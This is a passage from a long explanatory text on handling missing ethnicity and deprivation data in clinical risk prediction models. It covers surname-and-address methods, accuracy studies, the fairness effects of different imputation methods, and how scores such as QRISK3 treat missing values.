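The last term is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in the patient's small area. In an invented example, 70% of people with a certain surname are White, 25% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. The patient's area is home to 1 in every 100,000 White people in the country, 8 in every 100,000 Black people and 2 in every 100,000 people from other groups.

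| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 25.0% |
| Black | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 | 71.4% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 3.6% |

The surname alone suggests that the patient is White, but adding the address makes Black the most likely group. Labelling every such patient as Black would still be wrong for 29% of them, so it is better to include the group probabilities in the imputation model, alongside the clinical variables and the outcome.

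The formula makes the usual "naive" assumption that surname and area are independent within each group. This assumption fails if, for example, Black people with this surname tend to live in different places from other Black people. Surnames are also misleading when people take a spouse's name, and they are little help in identifying people of mixed ethnicity. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, still describe BISG as the state of the art where race is unrecorded.

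A later version adds first names. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* used it to fill in race and ethnicity for 45% of patients. In earlier work by the same researchers, the method's C-statistics for identifying members of four groups were between 0.93 and 0.97. They left American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial patients out of the analysis because there were too few. Health insurers use the method on a larger scale. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, an extended version supplied race and ethnicity for 81% of members of a Massachusetts health plan. Researchers also use such proxies to audit models for fairness when group membership is unknown.

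Other clues usually add less. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* reports that using patients' preferred language reduced the share of missing race and ethnicity data in three New York emergency departments only from 9.7% to 8.6%.

### Accuracy in English cancer records

Ryan and colleagues tested several proxies for ethnicity on 111,694 people in the West Midlands who had one of five common cancers between 2001 and 2007. Hospital records lacked an ethnicity for 23.6% of them, and adding breast screening records lowered this only to 22.6%. The researchers also tried two name-recognition programs, Nam Pehchan, which looks for South Asian names, and Onomap, which covers more groups. Another proxy was the ethnic mix of each patient's census area, which had about 1,500 residents. They then combined the names and areas with age, sex, deprivation,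 cancer type, treatment, survival and other variables in a full imputation model. They fitted this model to half of the patients with a known ethnicity and tested it on the other half.

| Ethnicity in hospital record | Correctly identified by name | By census area | By full model | Share of the full model's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| South Asian | 90.5% | 7.4% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
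| Black | 4.4% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 63.6% |
| Chinese/Other | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| Mixed | Not covered | 0% | 0% | No one labelled |

Imputing ethnicity from names worked well for South Asian patients but failed for Black patients, many of whom have the same surnames as White British people. Imputing it from area failed for every minority group, because few areas in the region had a non-White majority, so the most likely group was almost always White.

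These figures describe best guesses, but multiple imputation draws each value at random according to its estimated probability. A patient with a 10% chance of being Black is therefore labelled Black in about one in ten imputed datasets, although a best guess would never label them Black. As a result, 1.6% of the imputed values were Black, close to the 1.7% among patients with a recorded ethnicity. This agreement doesn't show that the imputed values are accurate, because standard imputation tends to reproduce the recorded mix whether or not it is right. With clues to ethnicity this weak, imputation also adds little information about Black patients' outcomes, and the wider confidence intervals should reflect that.

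### Accuracy in American COVID-19 data

Gaps were larger in the national COVID-19 data of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*, Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022) report that about 35% of cases still lacked this information in January 2022. In the data they analysed, from the first nine months of 2020, race was missing for 35.8% of cases and Hispanic ethnicity, which American forms ask about separately, was missing for 47.2%. The share with no race recorded ranged from 0.5% in the District of Columbia to almost 100% in Oklahoma.

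Most clinical details were missing too, so the researchers imputed race and ethnicity from age, sex and 18 facts about the patient's county, such as its ethnic mix and median income. One model imputed a separate yes-or-no answer for each of the six races on the form, and the other imputed a single variable with six categories.

To test the models, they took 114,793 cases from Minnesota and Utah with complete data and deleted values to match the pattern of missing data in other states. The table shows results from the harder of two tests, which removed race, ethnicity or both from 64% of cases. Each figure is a group's rate of COVID-19 divided by the rate among White people.

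| Group | True ratio | Dropping incomplete cases | Imputing six yes-or-no answers | Imputing one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 4.84 | 8.74 | 5.11 | 4.88 |
| Black | 4.22 | 1.95 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| Asian | 1.72 | 0.99 | 2.34 | 2.57 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 9.05 | 16.63 | 8.92 | 9.59 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.83 | 3.69 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| Multiple or other | 1.75 | 1.46 | 3.21 | 1.31 |

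Dropping incomplete cases nearly doubled the ratio for some groups and more than halved it for Black people. Imputed estimates were much closer to the truth for most groups, but the estimate for Asian people was still at least 36% too high, and both imputation models did worse than dropping incomplete cases for the "multiple or other" group. One likely reason is that the first model assigned this category too often, because 32% of Hispanic people had ticked "other race", compared with 4.3% of non-Hispanic people. In the easier test, with 26% of cases incomplete, the six-answer model was within about 10% of the truth for every group.

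The design favoured imputation because the imputation model included the variables that determined which values were deleted. When Zhang and colleagues made deletion also depend on race and ethnicity, the six-answer model still beat complete-case analysis for every group except "multiple or other". The study estimated how common a disease was in each group and did not test a risk score.

### Accuracy in children's hospital records

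Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, compared four imputation methods in children treated for *Staphylococcus aureus* infections at two Atlanta hospitals. Of 5,309 children, 3.7% had no recorded race and 30.3% had no recorded ethnicity (Hispanic or not). The methods were logistic regression, a random forest of 500 decision trees, nearest neighbours (the majority group among the ten most similar children) and chained equations. They used sex, age, type of insurance and facts about the neighbourhood, but not names. The researchers tested the methods on 554 children whose race and ethnicity were known.

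| Method | Race correct, all children | Black | White | Other | Hispanic or not correct, all children | Hispanic children identified | Children labelled Hispanic (truth: 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0% | 90.1% | 16.4% | 18 |
| Random forest | 79.8% | 67.9% | 89.4% | 4.8% | 90.4% | 32.7% | 34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9% | 75.8% | 92.4% | 0% | 91.2% | 18.2% | 14 |
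| Chained equations | 73.6% | 67.3% | 80.2% | 9.5% | 86.6% | 29.1% | 51 |

An accuracy of about 90% for ethnicity is close to the 90.1% that would come from classifying every child as non-Hispanic. All four methods missed at least two thirds of the Hispanic children.

Chained equations had the lowest overall accuracy, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers scored a single random draw from this method and the best guess from each of the others. A random draw should be wrong more often. If a child has a 70% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another, the best guess is right 70% of the time and a random draw 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The last column is closer to what a developer of a risk score needs. Chained equations labelled 51 children as Hispanic, nearly the true number, while nearest neighbours, the most accurate method, labelled only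 14.

All these accuracy tests use people whose ethnicity is known, which is a weakness because a method that works for them may do worse for people whose ethnicity is missing. In Atlanta, the children with missing ethnicity lived in neighbourhoods where 57% of residents were Black on average, compared with 35% for the children with recorded ethnicity.

### Reading clinical notes

Doctors' letters and notes sometimes state an ethnicity that is missing from the coded field, but until recently someone had to read them to find it. For *Understanding the intersections between ethnicity, area-level deprivation, and inpatient-related features*, a London study of patients with psychosis, researchers searched the notes of 343 patients by hand for words such as "Black" and "Asian". A second reader checked a tenth of the assignments and agreed with 91% of them.

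Language models can now do this for far more records, but developers have to decide whether the model should only extract stated ethnicity or also guess it. *PAINT* (2026), a system for extracting information about pain from medical texts, instructs its model to report ethnicity only when the text mentions it and never to infer it from names or places. Ethnicity extracted this way has the same standing as a code entered by staff, while a guess from indirect hints is another proxy and belongs in the imputation model as a probability.

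Ethnicity statements recovered from notes can still be a biased sample. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post about extracting race from notes, argues that gaps in the record reflect judgements about whose identity matters clinically and whose can be presumed. If doctors mention ethnicity mainly when a patient is not White, the notes will fill the gaps for minorities but leave White patients' ethnicity missing. A developer therefore needs to know how often the extraction model finds an ethnicity in each group, as well as how often it is right.

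### Deprivation without a postcode

For patients without a usable postcode, the developer can impute the deprivation score by chained equations, using linear regression instead of the multinomial model. Smoking, ethnicity and weight help to predict deprivation, but the GP practice is probably a better predictor because most patients live near their practice. The average score of the practice's other patients is therefore a reasonable starting point.

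The missing-at-random assumption fails for homeless patients, however. The imputation model is fitted to people with addresses, so it gives a homeless patient the deprivation score of a housed patient with a similar record. A developer could shift the imputed scores upwards, as in the δ adjustment, but there is no census figure for the size of the shift. Recording homelessness as a separate predictor is safer where the notes or a dummy postcode reveal it.

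Clinical notes may also describe a patient's own circumstances. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) describes a language model that looks for 13 kinds of social information in notes. It identified 95.8% of the patients who had any, compared with 2.8% for diagnostic codes. Information about patients can also come from linked records. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* linked south London mental health records to the 2011 census. Both sources describe the person, whereas a deprivation index describes the area, so they cannot directly fill gaps in the index, but they can help predict the missing values or provide a better measure to replace the index.

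Using an area's score as if it measured a person's own poverty causes errors even when no data are missing. Suppose that 30% of residents are poor in one area and 10% in another, and that in both areas poor people have a risk of 12% and others 8%. A model that uses only the area score predicts the average risk in each area, which is 9.2% in the first and 8.4% in the second. These predictions differ by only 0.8 points, although poor people's risk is 4 points higher than their neighbours'. For poor people, the prediction is 2.8 points too low in the first area and 3.6 points too low in the second. An attribute-blind model averages risks in the same way, and multiple imputation of missing area scores cannot remove the resulting error.

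### Is it wrong to assign people an ethnicity?

Many people object to imputing ethnicity at all. Ethnicity is how people describe themselves, and a program that infers it from a surname or street may override that description and rely on stereotypes. Li and colleagues add that wrong assignments mostly affect small groups, and that surname methods raise privacy concerns because they need identifiable data.

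The usual reply is that multiple imputation does not decide anyone's ethnicity. *Censcyt*, a paper on laboratory cell measurements, states the general principle that imputation aims to estimate the model's parameters soundly, not to replace the missing values. The patient who was White in 21 datasets and Asian in five has no single imputed ethnicity. The developer keeps the averaged coefficients, can delete the datasets, and adds nothing to the medical record.

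This reply is convincing for random draws used in this way, but it does not cover software that gives each person a single label, especially if the label stays on file and a later user could mistake it for the patient's own answer. Records in which staff assumed the patient's ethnicity already have this problem, and *Impact of inconsistent ethnicity recordings on estimates of inequality* notes that they exist in London mental health services too. Li and colleagues recommend using imputed race and ethnicity mainly to check research results for bias, and never to make decisions about individual patients.

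Not imputing also requires assumptions. For example, counting everyone with a missing ethnicity as White assumes a 100% probability that each of them is White.

Imputation is hardest to justify for patients who were asked their ethnicity and declined to answer. It uses their records to estimate something they chose to withhold, even if no one sees the result. Their refusal may also depend on their ethnicity, so the imputed probabilities are probably least reliable for them. Where records code refusals separately, as English emergency data do, a developer could at least exclude these patients from imputation and check whether the coefficients change.

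## Does imputation narrow the gaps between groups?

There is little evidence that imputation makes a score fairer, and nearly all of it comes from studies that imputed laboratory results or other clinical predictors for patients of known ethnicity. Imputation could plausibly help because it lets a developer keep the patients whom a complete-case model would drop, and in several databases those patients come disproportionately from minority groups.

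Some of these findings should hold for missing ethnicity too, since the success of any imputation depends on why values are missing. But a developer who knows each patient's ethnicity can impute a blood test separately within each group and then measure the gap between groups. Neither is possible for patients whose ethnicity is missing. Errors in imputed ethnicity also move patients between groups, which distorts the estimated difference between those groups, while errors in an imputed blood test distort that test's weight in the model.

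### Why one group has emptier records

The most thorough study, *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), describes three scenarios in which medical care leaves groups with different patterns of missing data. Under "limited access", a group has fewer test results because it gets less care, for example because of poor insurance or a long journey to hospital. Under "misinformed collection", doctors follow guidelines that suit a different group. Men with heart failure report chest pain more often than women, who more often report fatigue, so a guideline that calls for a heart scan after chest pain leaves more women without one. Under "confirmation bias", doctors take or record a measurement only when they expect it to be informative. GPs, for instance, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight.

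In the first two scenarios, the values are missing at random if the record contains the patient's group and the symptoms that prompted the test. Under confirmation bias, they are missing not at random.

### When a group's own average is the worse guess

A developer who worries about fairness might fill each gap with the average for the patient's own group instead of the average for everyone. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that this can make the filled-in values less accurate for the group it was meant to help.

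Suppose the recorded weights of a minority group average 90 kg, and those of the whole population average 80 kg. If doctors mostly weigh patients who look heavy, the minority patients with no recorded weight might average only 78 kg. Imputing the group average would then overestimate their weights by 12 kg on average, while imputing the population average would overestimate them by only 2 kg. The group average would be the better choice if these unweighed patients averaged more than 85 kg, halfway between the two averages.

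The recorded weights are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to choose a method. A similar result has been proved for fairness, where group averages can widen the difference in error between the minority and everyone else. Imputed ethnicity can also widen this difference, as in Case 2 of the worked example.

### No method wins in every scenario

Jeanselme and colleagues then simulated 101,000 patients, of whom only 1,000 belonged to the minority. Two thirds of each group had a disease, which changed two measurements, but in a different way in each group. The researchers deleted half of the second measurements among minority patients (limited access), among patients with a high first measurement (misinformed collection) or among patients with a high second measurement (confirmation bias). They filled the gaps in five ways:

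- the population average
- the group average
- chained equations without group membership
- chained equations with group membership
- chained equations with group membership, plus missingness indicators, which are yes-or-no predictors that tell the risk model whether a value was missing

They fitted a logistic regression to the results and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. All five methods gave similar AUROCs for the whole population, which is unsurprising because the majority group makes up 99% of it. But the choice of method could matter a great deal for the minority group, whose AUROC under limited access differed by more than 0.1 between the two kinds of average.

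The method with the smallest gap between groups differed in each scenario. It was the group average under limited access, chained equations without group membership under misinformed collection, and chained equations with indicators under confirmation bias. The indicators helped the minority under confirmation bias but harmed it under limited access.

Even these rankings are not robust. In an earlier version of the study, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) simulated a tenth as many patients and found that adding group membership to the chained equations made no clear difference under confirmation bias. In the larger simulation, adding it widened the gap.

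### Intensive care patients

The same researchers tested the methods on MIMIC III, a public database of American intensive care records. For 36,296 adults who had survived their first 24 hours, they predicted death within the following week from the latest results of 67 laboratory tests. Many results were missing because doctors do not order every test. Patients who died had more test orders on the first day, on average, than survivors (7.6 against 5.7), while female, Black and publicly insured patients each had about half an order fewer than their comparison groups.

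Using group membership in the imputation hardly changed the overall AUROC, which was 0.73 to 0.75 with averages or chained equations and rose to 0.78 to 0.79 with missingness indicators. The gaps between groups varied more. Chained equations with group membership and indicators gave the smallest AUROC gap between Black and other patients but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients, so a developer who checked only ethnicity would have chosen the worst method for insurance.

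The choice of imputation method could even reverse which group was worse off. The researchers imagined a hospital that gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risks. When they filled gaps with population averages, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients, but when they used group averages, it missed a larger share.

These comparisons are uncertain. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, and the overall AUROC had a standard error of about 0.01, so the standard error of a gap between two groups must be larger. The study did not report calibration by group. Its imputation models used the other predictors but left out the outcome, which can bias random draws, as described earlier. The results are good evidence that fairness depends on the imputation method, but weak evidence for preferring any one method.

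### Pancreatic cancer in four groups

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, tested how a model would work in routine use at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The model does not use race. It predicts pancreatic cancer within 18 months from age, abdominal pain, weight change, long-term blood sugar and the change in a liver test. The last three predictors were often missing. Only 40,300 of the 350,677 patients in the test data had all five, so almost nine in ten would have had no score without some way to handle the gaps.

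The researchers refitted the model to data from 801,239 earlier patients and compared three strategies. The first uses eight sub-models instead of imputation, one for each combination of available predictors, and applies the one that matches the patient's record. The second, "stacked" multiple imputation, adds new patients to the development data and imputes missing values in both together. The third, "fixed" chained equations, fills in missing values one after another with equations saved from the development data.

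The table gives the C-index, a version of the C-statistic for outcomes that develop over time. The last column gives the number of cancers among the 1% of patients in each group with the highest predicted risks. The strategies always appear in the order sub-models, stacked, fixed.

| Group | Cancers | C-index | Cancers in the group's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 115 | 0.84, 0.78, 0.81 | 28, 15, 25 |
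| Black | 36 | 0.87, 0.80, 0.82 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Hispanic | 79 | 0.85, 0.79, 0.83 | 13, 12, 17 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 21 | 0.89, 0.82, 0.87 | 7, 3, 6 |

The C-index was lowest for White patients under every strategy. The difference between the best and worst groups was 0.05 with sub-models, 0.04 with stacked imputation and 0.06 with fixed equations. Stacked imputation had the narrowest gap, but only because it ranked patients less accurately in all four groups.

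With so few cancers, chance could explain most of the differences between groups. A rough calculation puts the C-index's margin of error at about ±0.09 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and ±0.07 for Black patients. One more cancer in the top 1% would raise the share detected by nearly 5 percentage points for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and nearly 3 for Black patients.

Calibration was poorest for Black patients under all three strategies, though stacked imputation did best for them. Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that pancreatic cancer is more common in this group, with about 1.1 cases per 1,000 patients in the test data compared with 0.8 among White patients. If so, an attribute-blind model would underestimate their risk, and better estimates of missing blood tests cannot be expected to correct that. The error would also matter more in practice than the last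 column suggests, because the study selected the top 1% of each group separately, whereas a clinic with one threshold for everyone would flag too few Black patients.

### Filling gaps with the real answers

An emergency department study avoided the errors of imputation by filling gaps with diagnoses that staff entered later. Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, used 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore by Black and non-Hispanic White patients. They studied TriageGO, which helps nurses decide who needs care first by predicting hospital admission, an emergency procedure, and death or intensive care. Its predictors exclude race but include the problem list, where doctors note a patient's conditions.

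The researchers trained the models on the problem lists as they stood when the patient arrived. They then tested the models twice on the same visits, first with those lists and then with the lists as they stood when the patient left. The table shows the results for predicting admission, using a predicted risk of 20% as the threshold for false negatives and false positives.

| Problem list on arrival, then on leaving | Black patients | White patients |
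|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.773, then 0.830 | 0.741, then 0.799 |
| Average calibration error, percentage points | 1.9, then 0.9 | 7.1, then 3.7 |
| False negative rate | 41.7%, then 27.3% | 38.5%, then 22.6% |
| False positive rate | 19.9%, then 22.6% | 26.4%, then 31.6% |

Fuller lists improved the ranking of patients in both groups by almost the same amount, and the same was true for the other two outcomes. The gap in calibration error shrank from 5.2 to 2.8 points, but the gap in false positive rates grew from 6.6 to 9.0 points. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing diagnoses probably do not cause large racial disparities in this tool.

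That conclusion applies only to missing entries that staff eventually filled in. On arrival, the problem list was empty for about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end of the visit, it was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of White patients'. Black patients were more likely to leave before anyone saw them (15.1% versus 12.6%) or to go home without being admitted, so staff had fewer chances to add a diagnosis.

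The improvement is also probably larger than any imputation method could achieve, because some of the added conditions began during the stay and staff have more time to update the condition lists of patients they admit. The results did not change when the researchers left out later entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that often begin in hospital.

### What imputation throws away

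A missing value can itself be informative. According to *Potential source of bias in AI models*, which examines lactate tests in intensive care, developers often fill in a normal result when doctors did not order a test. Suppose that 800 patients had no test and a 2% risk of dying, and that 200 otherwise similar patients had a normal result and a 6% risk, because something about them had worried a doctor. If developers filled in normal results for the untested patients, a model could not distinguish the two sets and would give everyone the average risk of 2.8%, less than half the true risk of the tested patients. If most of the tested patients came from one group, most of the underprediction would fall on that group.

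Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, studied classifiers that must have similar error rates in every group. They proved that for any loss of accuracy below one third, there is a dataset on which imputing before training reduces accuracy by at least that much, whatever the imputation method, type of classifier or amount of data. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how much imputation would reduce accuracy on typical health records.

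Their simplest remedy is to add missingness indicators, which they tested on American income and re-arrest data from which they had deleted values. The indicators made little difference when values were deleted at random or based on recorded data, but clearly improved the balance between accuracy and fairness when deletion depended on the missing values themselves. In the hospital data of Jeanselme and colleagues, the indicators improved accuracy, as expected, but widened the AUROC gaps by sex and by insurance.

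Feng and colleagues deliberately left out the case where group membership is missing. The equivalent remedy for ethnicity would be a separate "unknown" category. In Case 1 of the worked example, that category would look like an excellent predictor, since the risk was 3.1% for patients with missing ethnicity and 11.0% for the rest. But staff recorded some patients' ethnicity because the event had happened, so a doctor using the score beforehand would not see the same pattern.

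### Gaps that look like zeros

In the emergency department's problem lists, a patient without diabetes and a patient whose diabetes nobody recorded both have a zero. Standard methods for missing data cannot handle this because they need to know which values are missing. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied this problem in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. Their main example is American government data, which include the medical claims of people with public insurance but often not those of people with private insurance.

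In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have diabetes. The risk of a heart attack is 20% with diabetes and 10% without. The records show every case of diabetes in group A but only half of those in group B.

| | Recorded diabetes | No recorded diabetes | True risk with no recorded diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 800 | 10.0% |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |

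A model fitted to both groups predicts a 20% risk for patients with recorded diabetes and 10.6% for everyone else. The apparent effect of diabetes shrinks because "everyone else" includes people whose diabetes wasn't recorded. The larger harm is in treatment, because doctors using a 15% threshold would treat all 200 people with diabetes in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B.

Akpinar and colleagues proved for linear models that under-reporting shrinks a predictor's weight and shifts some of it to correlated predictors. In theory, the group with more under-reporting can receive more or less than its proper share of high-risk predictions, but in most of their experiments it received less.

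They also tried the usual remedies, mainly on income data and on re-arrest data in which they had replaced some people's number of previous offences with zero:

- Dropping the predictor ignores real differences between groups. Without hours worked, the income model placed too many women among the highest earners.
- Dropping everyone with a zero can recover the correct weights, but the false zeros are still there when someone uses the model. In the re-arrest data, this made the disparity worse.
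- Multiple imputation has to treat every zero as missing, so it also replaces the true ones. In the re-arrest data, it reversed the disparity and reduced accuracy.

Their own method corrects the weights during fitting and then replaces each zero with the average true value among people with a zero. In the diabetes example, 100 of the 900 patients in group B without a recorded diagnosis have diabetes, so the method would enter 0.11 for each of the 900 and predict a risk of 11.1%. The group's average risk is then correct, but doctors still cannot tell which 100 need treatment.

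The method reduced disparities in the re-arrest data with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the developer must know or estimate how much is unreported in each group. The developer must also know each person's group, so this version cannot be used for patients with missing ethnicity.

The researchers also used real data from an American county on newborns and their families. They predicted which children the authorities would remove from home within three years, so that the county could offer those families extra support. When they deleted the mental and behavioural health data of privately insured mothers, the model selected publicly insured families about 10% more often. Leaving out those predictors for everyone reversed this difference but increased the selection of Black families when the support programme had few places.

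### Studies that impute ethnicity or deprivation

Few studies impute ethnicity or deprivation and then report how accurate a clinical risk score is in each group. Pham and colleagues imputed ethnicity to estimate odds ratios for diabetes, and Li and colleagues measured how often the imputed values were right. Neither result shows whether imputation makes a risk score better calibrated for minority patients.

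The closest experiments come from general machine learning. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) compares ways of filling in a missing sensitive attribute before training a classifier to treat groups more equally. Imputation from similar people made the classifier fairer to the true groups, but the balance of fairness and accuracy was still much worse than with the real attribute. In *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024), Jiang, Fan and colleagues studied data in which people in some groups withhold their group more often than people in others. Their method estimates each person's group as a probability while learning the withholding rates, and it improved the balance of accuracy and fairness on image and tabular data. Both studies aimed for equal treatment by a classifier, which is a different goal from estimating risk correctly in each group.

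Clinical studies sometimes impute a social measure when preparing their data. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports results for Black and White patients with missing education levels replaced by the average for the patient's three-digit zip code area. These results do not isolate the effect of imputation on the gap between the groups.

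British researchers often assume that patients with missing ethnicity are White. Following QRISK3, *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* does this and excludes patients with no deprivation score. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* had no ethnicity data, so it scored everyone as White with QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. It notes that this would underestimate risk for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients and overestimate it for Black Caribbean patients and for Black African and Chinese men. *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms*, a Scottish test of two COVID-19 scores, also lacked ethnicity data, so it treated everyone as White British and could not check accuracy by ethnicity.

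A direct test would take records in which ethnicity is nearly complete, delete some of the ethnicity data in a realistic pattern, fit all three kinds of model and compare each group's O:E ratio with the ratio from the full data. It would need a very large dataset. *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm* followed 1.66 million vaccinated adults in Wales and still had too few hospital admissions and deaths to report accuracy by ethnic group.

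## What should a score do when the value is missing at the point of care?

The best imputation method for developing a model uses the outcome, which a GP calculating a ten-year risk does not yet know. Random draws made without the outcome would make the groups' predicted risks more similar. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, that standard multiple imputation has to be rerun on the new patient and the development data together, and a clinic seldom has the development data.

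One option is to give no score. The American pooled cohort equations need a value for every predictor, and some values must also fall within set limits, such as 130 to 320 mg/dl for total cholesterol. *Machine learning models to predict atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk* cites an earlier study in which about 25% of patients were ineligible for the equations. Withholding a score from everyone without a recorded ethnicity would mostly exclude people who seldom see a doctor.

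### One patient under six rules

In this invented example, a man has just registered with a GP and his record has no ethnicity. He is Pakistani. If he were White, his blood pressure, smoking and other predictors would give him a ten-year risk of 8.0%. In QRISK3, the hazard ratio for men, which multiplies the event rate throughout follow-up, is 1.61 for Pakistani patients and 0.70 for Black Caribbean patients, compared with the White category. His risk as a Pakistani man is therefore about

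1 − (1 − 0.08)^1.61 = 12.6%

and the same man would have a risk of 5.7% if he were Black Caribbean.

Suppose 50% of the men in his neighbourhood with similar records are White, 40% are Pakistani and 10% are Black Caribbean. In the development data, patients with no recorded ethnicity were 90% White, 6% Pakistani and 4% Black Caribbean. They also had a 15% lower event rate than otherwise similar patients of the same ethnicity, because they were healthier in ways the predictors did not capture.

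| Rule | What the software uses | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient | Pakistani | 12.6% |
| Assume the commonest group | White | 8.0% |
| "Unknown" category | The average patient with no recorded ethnicity | 7.0% |
| Single regression imputation | 0.5 White, 0.4 Pakistani and 0.1 Black Caribbean | 9.3% |
| Average of the group risks | 0.5 × 8.0% + 0.4 × 12.6% + 0.1 × 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Separate submodel | Patients with no recorded ethnicity and similar other predictors | 8.2% |

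With a statin threshold of 10%, he gets the offer only if someone asks him.

Asking the patient takes little effort and needs no statistical assumptions. Asking 1,000 men like him would find 400 who should be offered a statin. On the scale used earlier, where treating a person with risk r at threshold t is worth r − t, each of them would gain about 0.026 units, or about 10 units in total. But some patients decline to answer, and nobody can ask when software scores a whole practice list to decide whom to invite.

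Mode imputation fills in the most common group without using anything else in the record. It would give the same 8.0% even in a neighbourhood where nine in ten men were Pakistani.

Single regression imputation predicts the missing value from the other predictors, but not the outcome, using an equation fitted to the development data. For ethnicity, the software enters the predicted probability of each group in the risk formula instead of a yes or no. The result is slightly lower than the average of the group risks because risk does not rise in a straight line with the values entered.

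The average of the group risks is the quantity an attribute-blind model would estimate if it used the same neighbourhood information. A score that uses ethnicity when it is recorded and this average when it is missing therefore behaves like an attribute-blind model only for patients whose ethnicity is missing.

The remaining two rules treat the gap itself as information about the patient.

### What "unknown" tells the model

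For ethnicity, a missing indicator acts as an extra category, "unknown", with its own weight. The weight reflects both the ethnic mix of the patients with no recorded ethnicity and any difference in health between them and otherwise similar patients. In the example, this difference in health accounts for most of the drop to 7.0%.

Pattern submodels, which ranked patients best in the pancreatic cancer study described earlier, use a separate model for each combination of recorded and missing predictors. In the submodel for patients without a recorded ethnicity, every other predictor can have a different weight from the one it has when ethnicity is recorded. Neighbourhood gets a larger weight because it partly stands in for ethnicity, so the man's predicted risk is 8.2%, compared with 7.0% under the "unknown" category.

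The number of submodels doubles with each predictor that can be missing, so ethnicity and deprivation alone need four. Adding smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index raises the number to 64, and many of these would be fitted to data from few patients. The pancreatic cancer model had only three predictors that were often missing.

An "unknown" category is useful when values are missing for the same reasons in the clinic as in the development data, and when those reasons arise before the outcome in both. For example, patients who rarely see a doctor may be healthier and less likely to have their ethnicity recorded. If the other predictors do not capture this, missing ethnicity is a reasonable sign of lower risk. In data like Case 1 of the worked example, it is misleading because the event led staff to record ethnicity.

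The meaning of a "missing" category can also change when recording improves. Suppose that 1,000 patients have no recorded ethnicity: 900 who rarely visit the practice and have a risk of 3%, and 100 who declined to answer and have a risk of 12%. A model would estimate a risk of 3.9% for the category. The practice then texts all of them to ask their ethnicity, and 800 of the rare visitors reply. The 200 patients still in the category have an average risk of 7.5%, but the model still predicts 3.9%, so the O:E ratio is 1.9. Large changes in recording do happen, with ethnicity recorded for 25% of patients in the 2008 data for QRISK2 and 62% in the data for QRISK3.

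Replying to the text also changes the patient's score. The score of the man in the example would rise from 7.0% to 12.6% with no change in his health. If he shares the lower event rate of patients with missing ethnicity, his true risk is 10.8%, so the score is too low before he replies and too high afterwards.

### Matching the method across development, testing and use

A developer who has chosen a rule for the clinic still has to decide how to handle missing values when fitting the model and when testing it. Tsvetanova and colleagues ran the largest test of how these choices interact. They simulated 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation, the test on new patients. The models had two predictors, one always known and one sometimes missing, and 20% of patients had the outcome. There were 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, which varied:

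- the type of the incomplete predictor (a measurement or a yes-or-no variable)
- its effect on the outcome (none, or an odds ratio of about 1.65 per unit)
- its correlation with the other predictor (0 or 0.75)
- how often it was missing (10%, 20% or 50%)
- what its recording depended on, with five possibilities in the development data and the same five in the validation data.

The study compared complete-case analysis, mean or mode imputation, single regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels. For each combination, it examined whether the developer's method made the model worse in use than the true formula would have been, and whether the tester's method correctly measured accuracy in use.

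The first set of results is for a score that doctors will use only with complete data.

| What affects whether the value is recorded | Methods that worked in development | Methods that worked in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Complete-case, multiple imputation with the outcome, submodels | The same three |
| The other predictor | The same three | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The other predictor and the missing value | Complete-case, submodels | None |
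| The other predictor and the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| All three | No imputation method | None |

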